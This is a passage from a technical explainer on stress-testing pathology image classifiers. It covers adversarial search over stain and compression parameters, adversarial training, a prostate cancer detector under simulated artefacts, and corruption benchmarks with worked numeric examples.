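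maximise L(s(T(x; θ)), y) over θ, subject to d(θ, θ0) ≤ ε

Here, s is the network's score and y is the correct class. L is the loss, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct class. θ0 is the neutral setting, d measures the distance from it, and ε is the largest distance allowed.

The search maximises the loss because the loss changes gradually, whereas a flip is all or nothing. If a 5% increase in haematoxylin doesn't flip a patch, the loss can show whether 6% would be any closer to a flip, but the predicted class can't. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. For a tumour patch, this loss is 0.63 at a score of 0.53 and 0.71 at a score of 0.49.

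The search maximises the loss for the correct class rather than for the classifier's original prediction, which affects the fooling rate. With two classes, it pushes a patch that the classifier already gets wrong further from the threshold, so that patch will hardly ever flip. Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 patches right and the search flips 460 of them. The fooling rate is then 50% over the correctly classified patches and 46% over all patches. Neither figure includes wrong predictions that a different stain would have corrected. Counting those flips too requires maximising the loss relative to the original prediction.

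### Projected gradient descent on a stain

One of REET's two search methods is projected gradient descent, which needs access to the inside of the network. The gradient is the list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises as each parameter grows. Software computes it backwards, from the loss through the network to the pixel values and from there through the transformation to the parameters. The search then runs as follows:

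1. Start from the neutral setting or a random permitted one.
2. Transform the image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Move every parameter a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a parameter has passed its limit, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the class changes or the steps run out.

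The method's name refers to descent, although the search climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The group had already applied this method to pixel noise in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021). They stopped each search once the label had flipped with enough confidence or after a set number of steps.

In a hypothetical stain example, every pixel of a patch holds 0.5 units of haematoxylin and 0.4 units of eosin. With Ruifrok and Johnston's dye colours, the patch has a red value of 113.1 and a green value of 45.8. An invented classifier computes z as 0.02 × (red − green) minus a constant, which gives z = 0.12 for this patch. The score is 0.53, so the classifier labels the patch as tumour. The search can multiply the haematoxylin by h and the eosin by e, where h and e are each between 0.9 and 1.1.

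At the start, the slope of the loss is 0.45 for h and −0.32 for e, so more haematoxylin and less eosin both increase the loss. With a step size of 0.15, the first step raises h to 1.07 and lowers e to 0.95. The second step would take h to 1.13, but the projection brings it back to 1.10.

| Setting | h | e | z | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.120 | tumour |
| More haematoxylin only | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.028 | tumour |
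| Less eosin only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.047 | tumour |
| More of both dyes | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.088 | tumour |
| Search, after one step | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.025 | tumour |
| Search, after two steps | 1.10 | 0.90 | −0.039 | benign |

The search finds a flip here because it changes both dyes together, in opposite directions. A laboratory that tested each dye separately, or darkened the whole slide by 10%, would have found no flip. The red value drops by about 7 levels out of 255, blue drops by 4, and green hardly changes, so few people would notice the difference.

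*Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) also treats the dyes' colours as parameters. It runs projected gradient descent on the stain matrix and the dye amounts together. After each change, it rescales the dye colours to unit length so that a change in colour doesn't also alter the amount of dye.

### Stochastic search, which needs only the outputs

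Gradients don't help much with JPEG compression. A tiny change in the quantisation steps usually leaves every rounded coefficient unchanged, so the slope is zero until a coefficient jumps to a new value. A hospital that buys a classifier and can't see its weights also can't compute the gradients.

REET's other method, stochastic search, avoids both problems. In its simplest form, it draws random settings within the limits, transforms the image with each, runs the classifier and keeps the setting with the highest loss. In the 2026 benchmark, Yajnik and colleagues use gradients for pixel noise and stain, and stochastic search for compression, rotation and cropping. If a product returns a class without a score, random draws can still find flips, but they don't show which failed setting came closest.

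*Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) compares random search with a more sophisticated evolutionary search, which generally creates new settings by altering the best ones found so far. The paper still recommends trying random search because that method is simple and often hard to beat.

In the stain example, roughly one random draw in 30 lands in the corner of the permitted range where the patch's prediction flips. Twenty draws would find a flip a little under half the time and 100 draws would find one 97% of the time, whereas the gradient search found one in two steps.

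This example is easy for gradient search because it has only two smooth parameters and a very simple classifier. On real networks, gradient search can fail badly and make a specially trained network look robust when it isn't. Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs with random rotations and shifts, and it classified 66.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. After 200 steps of gradient search for the worst rotation and shift, accuracy was 66.1%. A grid search over the same range lowered it to 32.9%.

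Changes in stain may well be smoother than rotations, but the REET article does not compare the two searches. A precaution that takes little compute is to run both on a few hundred patches and count a patch as flipped if either search finds a change that flips its prediction.

### The tumour-detection experiment

Foote and colleagues tried REET on a network that decides whether a tissue image contains tumour cells. For each test image, they searched for settings of several transformations that would flip the prediction, and they found flips in images that looked almost unchanged. They report that the model was very sensitive to stain variation, but they give the flip rates only in a figure.

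This doesn't clearly show that stain is the most dangerous change in general, because a stain search can combine more parameters than a compression search. The changes also ranked differently in the 2026 benchmark by Yajnik and colleagues. That benchmark covers twelve foundation models, two older networks and four tissue datasets, and measures performance by AUC, averaged over a range of limits from weak to strong. A perfect average would be 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

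| Type of change | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Pixel noise, brightness, JPEG | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Stain and colour | about 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | about 0.8 to 1.0 |

Stain comes second here, but the benchmark doesn't establish the order either. It uses a common scale from 0 to 1 for each transformation's range of limits, but the strongest stain on that scale need not be as severe as the strongest blur. The first row also combines JPEG with pixel noise, although the two have very different causes. Values below 0.5 are possible because the search uses the correct label to push scores in the wrong direction.

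### Where the limits come from

When a user sets the limits by hand, that choice determines much of the result. In the stain example, limits of 0.95 and 1.05 would have left the patch classified as tumour.

Limits measured on real slides can still be too wide. Hong estimated the dyes in 1,000 images from several hospitals and set the limits to cover nearly all of the observed variation. These limits allow the dyes' colours to change by up to 20.2 degrees and their amounts by up to 98.7%. Taken literally, this lets the search remove almost all the haematoxylin or nearly double it. A patch with only about 1% of its haematoxylin left shows hardly any nuclei, so a flip from tumour to benign would be weak evidence of a fault in the classifier.

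The limit may be this wide partly because of estimation errors. Dye estimates from a small image are unreliable, and a limit near the maximum depends on the most extreme cases. Schoenpflug and colleagues steer each simulated stain towards a measured target instead of running an open search. For a search like REET's, a pathologist should at least look at the altered patches at the edge of the range before anyone interprets the fooling rate.

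### Adversarial training for free

Adversarial training means training a network on images altered to mislead it. The usual method runs several steps of gradient search on each batch, then updates the network's weights once. With seven search steps, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that much of this work is redundant. The backward computation that yields a slope for every weight can also yield a slope for every pixel, at almost no extra cost. Their method uses both at once:

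1. Add the current noise pattern to a batch of images and run the network forwards and backwards.
2. Change the weights to lower the loss, and change the noise to raise it.
3. Cut the noise back to its limit.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then move on to the next batch and start from the noise left over from the last one.

Dividing the number of passes through the dataset by m keeps the total number of updates, and hence the amount of computation, about the same as in ordinary training. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack is a 20-step gradient search for harmful pixel noise.

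| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 minutes |
| Seven search steps per update | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 minutes |

*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the "free" method still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training can take minutes.

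REET extends the method from pixel noise to transform parameters, θ. The network receives T(x; θ) instead of x + δ, where δ is the noise, and the backward computation continues through the transformation to θ. For a patch 224 pixels wide, pixel noise has 150,528 adjustable numbers, while a stain change has only a handful. In the stain example, each round would change the network's weights to make "tumour" more likely and change h and e to make it less likely, keeping h and e between 0.9 and 1.1.

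In the example, the harmful direction for a benign patch is the opposite of that for a tumour patch, with less haematoxylin and more eosin. If a benign patch follows a tumour patch, the leftover parameters would therefore start the next search at the wrong end, and some of the m repeats would be used to reverse this. Compression is a bigger problem because it has no useful gradient, and the article doesn't explain how the training handles it.

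After this training, Foote and colleagues report a "significant drop" in fooling rates across different transformations and a minor improvement in accuracy, but the text has no figures for either. The accuracy result rules out the possibility that the network became stable by giving almost every image the same answer.

### What the lower fooling rates support

The gain in accuracy is surprising, since the networks in the CIFAR-10 table lost 8 or 9 points on unaltered images. Perhaps realistic stain changes act as extra training examples, whereas pixel noise does not resemble anything on a normal slide. The gain could also be due to chance, because the accuracy of a similar tumour classifier in the group's 2021 study had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across repeated training and testing.

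The drop in fooling rates is probably real, at least for the changes the search can find. A harder search is still worth running after training, which may have made harmful settings harder to find without removing them, as in the rotation result above. Shafahi and colleagues checked for this by repeating their attacks with 100 steps and with several random starts, and accuracy under attack barely changed. The REET article reports no such check.

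The REET paper also reports no comparison with plain random augmentation, in which the software draws a new stain at random each time the network sees an image. Random augmentation is simpler, so a laboratory would want to know whether the search adds anything. Engstrom and colleagues found that searching helped for rotations and shifts of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy under a grid search was 31.4% after standard training, 32.9% after training with random changes, and 52.8% after training on the worst of ten random changes each time. The improvement might be smaller or larger for stain.

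The REET experiment used the toolbox's own transformations for both training and testing. A network may learn to handle REET's recolouring of a patch and still fail on a real slide from another laboratory, where section thickness, scanner and dye all differ at once. Training against one type of change can even make a network worse at handling another. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the worst rotation and shift for networks that classify handwritten digits. A network trained to resist pixel noise got 1.2% of the digits right, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network.

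The experiment supports only the claim that, on one tumour-detection task and with limits the authors chose, training against REET's transformations made the classifier harder to fool with those same transformations. A stronger test would use slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. Hong ran such a test with a different stain-training method, and accuracy at the unseen hospital was 93.9%, compared with 63.9% after ordinary training.

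## A prostate cancer detector tested under twelve kinds of image change

REET searches for the most harmful setting for each image. A simpler stress test applies the same change to every image and counts the errors. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prostate cancer detector and twelve kinds of image change. They didn't search for the most harmful settings, so their results are close to fixed-setting rates.

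### The detector, the patches and the changes

The group made the detector by retraining an InceptionResNetV2 neural network on about 1.5 million prostate patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection. In an earlier validation on outside slides, its accuracy was above 98%.

The researchers built six datasets from four sources. Each dataset has 50,000 tumour patches, 50,000 patches of benign glandular tissue and 20,000 of benign non-glandular tissue, such as fat, muscle and blood vessels. Dataset 1 comes from the detector's training images and serves as a control. Three of the datasets come from the same 51 slides, one per patient, scanned on three different machines. Anyone can download the patches, about 68 gigabytes, as *Datasets Digital Pathology and Artifacts, Part 1* (2021) and *Datasets Digital Pathology and Artifacts, Part 2* (2021).

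Except in the stain test, the software first recoloured every patch to one reference stain with Macenko's method, because the detector had learned from images in that stain. The software then applied one change at a time. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 means no errors.

| Change | Strengths tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 16 levels | Losses from the first level on |
| JPEG | Qualities below 80 | Slight loss from 75, above 0.95 down to 15, then a sudden drop |
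| Stain | Nine other stains, plus the original colours | Large losses for stains that look poor |
| Brightness | Steps of 10% up and down | Losses even from small steps |
| Contrast | Steps of 10% up and down | Losses even from small steps |
| Elastic deformation (stretched or squeezed tissue) | Five grid sizes | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| Dark spots, such as dust | One to three spots of three types | Larger losses with more spots |
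| Synthetic thread | One thread in ten possible positions | Down to 0.92 |
| Stray squamous cells from another tissue | One to three clusters | Small loss from one cluster, more from three |
| Greasy fingerprint | One oil drop | Below 0.98 |
| Rotation | Random | Above 0.976 |
| Mirroring | Random | Above 0.98 |

The list doesn't include a change of resolution. All patches had the same scale, about 0.5 µm per pixel.

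The detector did better on Dataset 1 than on the other five datasets under every image change. It seems to have partly memorized its training patches, so a stress test on training images would underestimate how often predictions flip on new slides.

### Why every patch starts out correct

The researchers kept only patches that the detector classified correctly before the change. Every error afterwards is therefore a flip, and the share of patches that become wrong is nearly the same as the fooling rate over correctly classified images. (The two differ slightly because the study's error counts leave out flips between the two benign classes.)

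The disadvantage is that the test misses wrong answers that become right, which could outnumber the new errors at mild strengths. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 patches start out wrong, and a faint blur corrects half of them while making 0.7% of the other 98,000 wrong. The fooling rate over all patches is 1.7%, and accuracy rises from 98.0% to 98.3%. A test restricted to the patches that started out right would measure only the 0.7% loss.

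A mirrored patch shows the tissue just as well as the original, so mirroring a complete set of patches should hardly affect accuracy. Mirroring lowers the F1 score in this test because the set contains only patches that the detector originally classified correctly. Patches that were barely right can become wrong, but there are no wrong ones that could become right. The small losses from mirroring and rotation therefore give a rough idea of how many patches are so close to the threshold that almost any change flips them. A similar loss from a fingerprint or a light blur isn't strong evidence that the change damages the image.

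### What an F1 score leaves open

The F1 score combines two measures. Precision is the share of patches labelled tumour that really are tumour, and recall is the share of tumour patches that the detector finds. If TP is the number of tumour patches found, FN the number missed and FP the number of benign patches labelled tumour, then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

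Very different sets of errors can produce the same score. With 50,000 tumour and 70,000 benign patches, all correct at the start, each row of this table gives an F1 of 0.95:

| Tumour patches missed | Benign patches labelled tumour | Share of all patches that flip | Share of tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,762 | 0 | 4.0% | 9.5% |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| 0 | 5,263 | 4.4% | 0% |

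An F1 of 0.95 in this study therefore corresponds to a fooling rate of a little over 4%, not 5%. The detector could get the same F1 whether it missed almost one tumour patch in ten or none at all.

The F1 score also depends on how common tumour is. Suppose a change makes the detector miss 5% of tumour patches and raise false alarms on 1% of benign ones. F1 would be 0.97 in these datasets. With the same error rates, it would be 0.87 if only 5,000 of the 120,000 patches were tumour, which is closer to a biopsy with a small cancer. F1 scores from this study are therefore hard to compare with those from studies with a different mix of tissue.

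### Blur that pathologists tolerate

At blur level 1, the detector missed 372 of 50,000 tumour patches (0.7%). At level 2, it missed 2,476 (5.0%), and accuracy fell steadily at higher levels. The researchers describe both levels as still tolerable to pathologists, but report no reading experiment to support this.

Level 2 uses a 3-pixel kernel, which OpenCV by default gives weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 in each direction. If the researchers used this default, a row of pixels with the values 60, 200, 60, 200 becomes 130 throughout, so the finest stripes disappear. In a coarser pattern of 60, 60, 200, 200, the difference between light and dark shrinks from 140 to 70. At 0.5 µm per pixel, these patterns repeat every 1 and 2 µm, roughly the scale of the grain inside a nucleus. A pathologist who mainly looks at the shape of the glands may hardly notice the change, but a network that relies on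 fine texture loses much of the information it uses.

Blur level 1 flipped 372 patches, although it should have had no effect. The researchers describe this level as a kernel of 1 pixel, and in OpenCV's source code the blur function copies the image unchanged at that size, so something else must have changed.

One possible cause is another processing step, such as saving the patch again or repeating the stain normalisation. All the blur results would then include this 0.7%, and the blur itself would account for only about 4 of the 5 percentage points at level 2. Alternatively, the kernel may have been larger than the paper states. The researchers also used Pillow, an image library whose Gaussian filter takes a blur radius instead of a kernel size. A radius of 1 pixel does blur the image, and a radius of 3 at level 2 would blur it about four times as widely as the OpenCV default.

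The group has published its code, and the line that calls the blur function should settle the matter. Until someone checks that line, the 372 flips are poor evidence that an almost invisible blur is harmful. The 2,476 flips at level 2 are too many to come from such a side effect unless it also grew with the level, but the exact strength of the level 2 blur is uncertain.

### JPEG does less harm than expected

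The JPEG baseline was quality 80, the same as the detector's training images. F1 fell slightly starting at quality 75, stayed above 0.95 down to quality 15, and then dropped suddenly.

The researchers report similar numbers of missed tumours and false alarms under compression. If the two numbers are equal, an F1 above 0.95 means the detector missed fewer than 2,500 tumour patches. JPEG compression at quality 15 therefore harmed detection about as much as the level 2 blur, or less. This is surprising because quality 15 discards far more data than any ordinary scanner setting, while the researchers consider the blur visually acceptable. Part of the reason may be that the network was trained on JPEG images but probably saw few blurred ones.

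Laboratories can't take a safe limit from this finding, because the loss at a given quality depends on how much detail the file still has. The first four datasets hold the same number of patches, but their archives range from 4.3 to 16.2 gigabytes, perhaps because some of the images had already lost more detail than others.

### Nine stains without the usual protection

For the stain test, the researchers took nine images from routine slides whose staining ranged from weak to strong and from poor to good in appearance. They recoloured every patch to match each of the nine images, and also tested the patches in their original colours. The detector lost substantial accuracy with stains that look poor to a pathologist. The scores for individual stains appear only in a graph.

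In normal use, the software normalises a badly stained slide by recolouring it to the reference stain before passing it to the network. The test skips this step, so it measures how sensitive the network is without normalisation. The loss in performance on a real badly stained slide could be smaller, because normalisation removes part of the difference, or larger, because a poor stain can hide structures that recolouring doesn't bring back.

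The test also can't show how much normalisation helps. The researchers chose patches the detector classified correctly in the reference stain, so that stain scores 1 by design and no other colouring can score higher. If they had chosen patches the detector classified correctly in their original colours, the originals would have scored 1 and the normalised versions would have scored lower. A fair comparison needs all the patches, including those the detector gets wrong.

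### Missed tumours and false alarms

Blur mainly caused the detector to miss tumours. Elastic deformation caused the most false alarms, but it also caused missed tumours, depending on the grid size. Some stains mostly made the detector miss tumours, while others mostly made it mistake benign tissue for tumour, so a threshold that corrects for one stain could worsen the errors under another.

Across all the changes, missed tumours were slightly more common than false alarms. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues point out that missed tumours are also more dangerous, because a pathologist will normally look at a region that the software marks as tumour, but nothing draws attention to one that it wrongly calls benign. *GrandQC*, a later paper on slide quality, attributes such silent failures to the fixed list of classes, which usually has no option for "unknown" or "uncertain".

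Almost all the false alarms came from glandular tissue. At JPEG quality 5, the worst condition, the detector mislabelled 138 of 20,000 non-glandular patches as tumour (0.7%). Under every other condition, it mislabelled fewer than 0.08%. Muscle and fat look so different from a gland that their scores are probably far from the threshold. Non-glandular patches make up a sixth of each dataset, so including them lowers the overall fooling rate. The rate among glandular patches alone would be about 20% higher.

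### Which patches flip

To find out what the flipped patches have in common, the researchers examined the errors in Dataset 3 under level 4 blur, which has a 7-pixel kernel. They took the network's internal description of each patch, a list of 1,536 numbers, and used t-SNE to place patches with similar lists close together on a map. A pathologist on the team then looked at the groups.

The missed tumour patches fell into two groups:

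- **Very little tumour.** These patches had only a few tumour glands, often a single one or less.
- **Tumour that resembles benign tissue.** These were well-differentiated cancers with a Gleason score of 3 + 3 = 6, a low grade, and cancers whose glands look like ordinary benign enlargement of the prostate.

The false alarms fell into four groups: inflamed tissue, glands containing debris more typical of cancer, tissue that had shrunk away from its surroundings (also more common in cancer), and high-grade prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia (HGPIN), a precancerous change in which cells inside a gland look like tumour cells.

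Blur flips the patches that were already hard to classify. Missing 5% of tumour patches at level 2 therefore matters most in a biopsy with a tiny cancer, because its few tumour patches are the kind that flip most easily.

Small, low-grade cancers are also hard to detect in unaltered images. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens* tested a newer algorithm on tissue from operations for an enlarged prostate. The algorithm missed two cancers, both small and in the lowest grade group. This fits the pattern, though two cases are weak evidence. The review *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* describes a classifier that found 97.1% to 100% of tumours in several outside groups of patients, but its performance still depended on artefacts and on benign tissue that mimics cancer.

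The same patches often flipped under several changes, as one would expect if their scores were close to the threshold. Blur, threads and dark spots also flipped many patches that no other change flipped, probably because they hide information, which threads and spots do at random places.

### Benign tissue near the threshold

Under some changes, including rotation, elastic deformation and higher contrast, the detector raised up to four times as many false alarms on Datasets 3 to 5 as on Datasets 2 and 6. It missed about the same number of tumours in both groups. The researchers attribute the extra false alarms to the source of the benign patches. In Datasets 3 to 5, these patches lay right next to tumours and often contained HGPIN, whereas many of those in Datasets 2 and 6 came from slides with little or no tumour.

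The scores before any change support this explanation. The average tumour score of the benign glandular patches was 0.032 to 0.045 in Datasets 3 to 5 and 0.023 in Dataset 6. Even with averages this low, a minority of patches can be borderline. For example, if 4% of patches score 0.31 and the rest score 0.01, the average is 0.022. If 10% score 0.31, the average is 0.040, and a modest change could flip two and a half times as many patches.

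However, the paper's text and table number the datasets inconsistently. According to the text, Datasets 3 to 5 show the same patients on three different scanners. The table lists the same scanner model for Datasets 3 and 5, and three different scanners, with 51 slides each, for Datasets 4 to 6. If the table is right, Dataset 6 shows the same slides as Datasets 4 and 5, and its lower number of false alarms is more likely to come from the scanner or the choice of patches than from the tissue.

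### Heat maps: weaker evidence or different evidence

The researchers used GradCAM to see which parts of a patch the network relied on. GradCAM measures how strongly each region of the network's last image layer raises the score for a class and displays the result as a heat map.

Under blur, the heat map of a tumour patch stayed roughly the same, even after the prediction flipped to benign at level 4. The network was still using the same glands but no longer classified them as tumour. The highlighted regions moved under different stains and under elastic deformation. This suggests that blur weakens the features the network already uses, while a new stain switches some features off and others on. It would also explain why blur errors are mostly in one direction and stain errors are in both.

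The evidence for this is thin, because the paper shows only one tumour patch for most of the changes and two for stain. The heat maps are also coarse. The last layer has only 8 × 8 positions, each covering a square of tissue about 19 µm wide, which is larger than a typical nucleus. A heat map can show that the network is still using the same gland, but not whether it has switched from the texture of the nuclei to their outline.

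### The same slides on three scanners

Images of the same slides from three scanners differed clearly in colour, brightness and contrast. On the t-SNE map, patches grouped by scanner instead of by tissue type, even after Macenko normalisation had matched their stains. Only a more powerful method removed the grouping. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network recolours images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real images of the target kind.

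The detector remained accurate on normalised patches from all the scanners, so its last step could evidently ignore most of the difference between scanners when making a diagnosis. But a network that retains information about the scanner can come to rely on it if, for instance, most of the cancers in its training set come from one machine.

Raising brightness and contrast harmed the detector's performance unusually badly on Dataset 5. The operator had calibrated that dataset's scanner by eye, while the other scanners used the manufacturer's settings. Its images may have started out so bright or high in contrast that a further increase pushed many pixels to the maximum value of 255, erasing the differences between them.

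Newer models still carry traces of the slide and scanner. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) tested seven foundation models on prostate tissue and used their features to predict which slide a patch came from, with 81% to 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed high after the images were converted to greyscale, so colour correction alone can't solve the problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also describes such models' features as entangled with the scanner and staining protocol.

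### One detector and simulated damage

Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues tested one detector for one cancer and simulated all the damage. *Stress testing pathology models with generated artifacts* (2021) took a similar approach with two other research models. According to *Improving Quality Control of Whole Slide Images by Explicit Artifact Augmentation* (2024), such stress tests focus mostly on synthetic artefacts. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues did paste some real material into their patches, such as stray cells and an oil drop, but they left out tissue folds because these are hard to imitate.

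The order of the steps was also artificial, because the software blurred or compressed patches after normalising their stain. In a laboratory, the damage comes first and can disrupt the normalisation. Each patch had only one kind of damage, although a real slide can be slightly dark, slightly blurred and compressed at the same time.

The large number of patches makes the results look more precise than they are. A dataset with 51 slides and 50,000 tumour patches has almost 1,000 tumour patches per slide. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the 50,000 patches carry about as much information as 250 independent ones. A miss rate of 5% would have a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%. Comparisons between blur levels are more reliable because they use the same patches.

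The ranking of changes by harm does not carry over to newer models. In the 2026 benchmark by Yajnik and colleagues, JPEG was among the most harmful changes and blur among the least. Their search for harmful settings and choice of strengths could explain much of this difference, as could their choice of patches. For the prostate part, they kept only patches in which the target class covered at least 75% of the area. This excluded patches with only one or two tumour glands, the kind for which blur easily flipped the detector's output in 2021.

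The networks may differ too. In *HistoFID*, blur disturbed Inception-v3 more than JPEG did, but this was not true of the foundation model Phikon-v2. The 2021 detector belongs to the same family as Inception-v3, although it learned from tissue instead of photographs, so the comparison is loose.

*Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* found that foundation models were no more resistant to blur than small networks trained for the task. That study used tiny images of single cells with a different kind of stain, so the result may not apply to prostate patches. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that three foundation models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were fairly robust to stain and scanner changes in real slides of soft tissue tumours, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

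## Nine image corruptions at five strengths

The prostate study tested only one detector, so its results may be specific to that network. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark that compares 13 networks on the same damaged images of tissue. It applies nine kinds of damage, called corruptions, at five severity levels. Unlike REET, it doesn't search for the most harmful setting for each image.

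Two of the corruptions, JPEG compression and pixelation, come from file handling. Two others are defocus and motion blur. Three change brightness, saturation or hue, and the last two cover part of the tissue with marks or bubbles. The patches come from PatchCamelyon, the lymph node set, and from LocalTCGA, a set based on The Cancer Genome Atlas. The researchers trained the networks on uncorrupted images and corrupted only the validation images.

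### How the benchmark scores a network

Let E(c, s) be the share of patches that a network classifies wrongly under corruption c at severity s. The average corruption error is the mean over all 45 combinations:

CE = (1/45) × sum of E(c, s) over nine corruptions and five severities

The relative corruption error, rCE, compares this with the error on unaltered images. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, built a larger benchmark with 21 corruptions and calculate a separate ratio for each:

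rCE(c) = (mean of E(c, s) over five severities) / (error on unaltered images)

Neither number is a fooling rate, because both include patches that the network already got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also report a corruption error of confidence (CEC), which is based on the ranking of a network's confidence scores instead of its predictions. A useful classifier's confidence should fall as the image gets worse.

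### Main results

Corruption roughly doubled the networks' error and made their confidence scores unreliable. AlexNet, an image network from 2012, misclassified 20.99% of patches under JPEG compression and 38.50% under changes in hue. Error rates were mostly below 20% under marks and above 30% under defocus blur. Compression therefore seemed milder than colour or focus changes, which fits the results for the prostate detector.

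Zhang and colleagues also tested whether networks that do well on ordinary validation images do well on the test set. On one dataset, the correlation between validation error and test error was −0.02. With only 13 networks, the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.54, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible. The paper attributes this result to different datasets in its introduction and results section. Using the corrupted images for validation raised the correlation.

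### Why severity 3 of blur is not severity 3 of JPEG

A severity level is a position on a corruption's list of settings. Severity 3 blur is stronger than severity 2 blur, but it does not necessarily remove as much detail as severity 3 JPEG compression. How harmful each corruption appears therefore depends on the settings chosen for its list.

Measurements in *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* (Ji, Yook and colleagues, 2026) show how much the list matters. The researchers trained networks to outline lung tumours and tested them on images compressed at ten strengths with JPEG2000, a newer relative of JPEG. A rate of 10 means the compressed file is one tenth of the original size. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas divided by the sum of the two areas. A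 perfect outline scores 1.

The table takes two possible five-level scales from their results and averages the scores for two networks, SegFormer and a U-Net with a MobileNetV3 encoder.

| Rates used as severities 1 to 5 | Severity 3 | SegFormer | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, for comparison | – | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | Rate 15 | 0.766 | 0.801 |
| 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 | Rate 40 | 0.626 | 0.771 |

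On the same tissue, the same SegFormer network loses 0.055 on the milder scale and 0.195 on the harsher one. A benchmark might therefore rank compression below blur if it used the milder scale, but above blur if it used the harsher one.

Blur has the same problem. In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, accuracy on small cell images was fairly stable up to a blur width of 0.4 pixels but clearly lower at widths of 0.8 and above, so testing five levels between 0.1 and 0.4 would make blur look harmless.

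Huang and colleagues agreed with senior pathologists on the worst plausible level of each corruption, then divided the range into even steps. This ties the scale to practice, but even steps in a setting may not cause even steps in damage. For example, the prostate detector was hardly affected across most of the JPEG scale, then failed abruptly near the bottom.

### What an average can hide

Suppose network A gets 20% of patches wrong under each of the nine corruptions, while network B gets 15% wrong under eight of them and 60% wrong under defocus. Both have an average corruption error of 20%, so the average doesn't show that a laboratory whose scanner sometimes loses focus should prefer A.

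The results of Huang and colleagues contain a real case. To allow for some corruptions being harder than others, they divide a network's errors under each corruption by AlexNet's and multiply by 100. On PatchCamelyon, the network VGG16 scored as follows:

| Condition | VGG16's errors, with AlexNet's set to 100 |
|---|---|
| Average of 19 corruptions | 55.4 |
| Stain deposits | 25.6 |
| Defocus | 97.0 |
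| Overexposure | 127.3 |

On average, VGG16 makes about half as many errors as AlexNet, but it has almost no advantage on out-of-focus patches and does worse than AlexNet on overexposed ones. VGG16's error rate is about 32% on overexposed patches, compared with 4.2% on unaltered ones.

An equal-weight average also does not account for how often each problem occurs. In the 2022 benchmark, bubbles count as much as JPEG, although few patches contain a bubble and nearly every slide file has lossy compression. The severities count equally too, although a laboratory may meet severity 1 every day and severity 5 once a year. The average also gives a missed tumour the same weight as a false alarm. Blur mainly made the prostate detector miss tumours, so a modest rise in average error could include a serious loss of sensitivity. For clinical use, the 45 separate error rates are more useful than their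 mean, preferably with missed tumours and false alarms listed separately.

### A second benchmark: MedMNIST-C

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) provides corrupted versions of 12 medical image collections, including PathMNIST, a set of tissue patches in nine classes. The 11 corruptions for PathMNIST resemble the 2022 set, but add contrast changes and stain deposits and leave out hue.

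They use balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes so that a common class can't dominate. Their relative measure subtracts the clean error instead of dividing by it:

rBE(c) = sum of (BE(c, s) − BE clean) for the network / the same sum for AlexNet

The choice matters when networks differ in accuracy. In the overexposure example, VGG16's error rose to 7.7 times its clean value and AlexNet's to 2.0 times, which makes VGG16 look almost four times as fragile. In percentage points, VGG16's error rose only about twice as much as AlexNet's (28 points compared with 13).

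Most of the published results are averages over all 12 collections, which include chest X-rays and retina photographs, so they are weak evidence about tissue. One set of figures covers PathMNIST alone. It gives the AUC of ResNet18, a small network, on the corrupted patches after different kinds of training. (AUC is on a scale from 0 to 100 here.)

| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 92.5 |
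| CutMix (swaps pieces between images) | 91.0 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images) | 95.9 |
| RandAugment (random general-purpose edits) | 96.8 |
| Benchmark corruptions, leaving out the family under test | 95.7 |
| All the benchmark corruptions | 99.7 |

Training on the corruptions used in the test nearly removed the problem. When Di Salvo and colleagues left the tested family of corruptions out of training, so that a network tested on blur had never trained on blur, their method did slightly worse on tissue than RandAugment. A high score on a corruption benchmark therefore means much less if the network trained on that benchmark's corruptions.

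### Compression: a long plateau, then a drop

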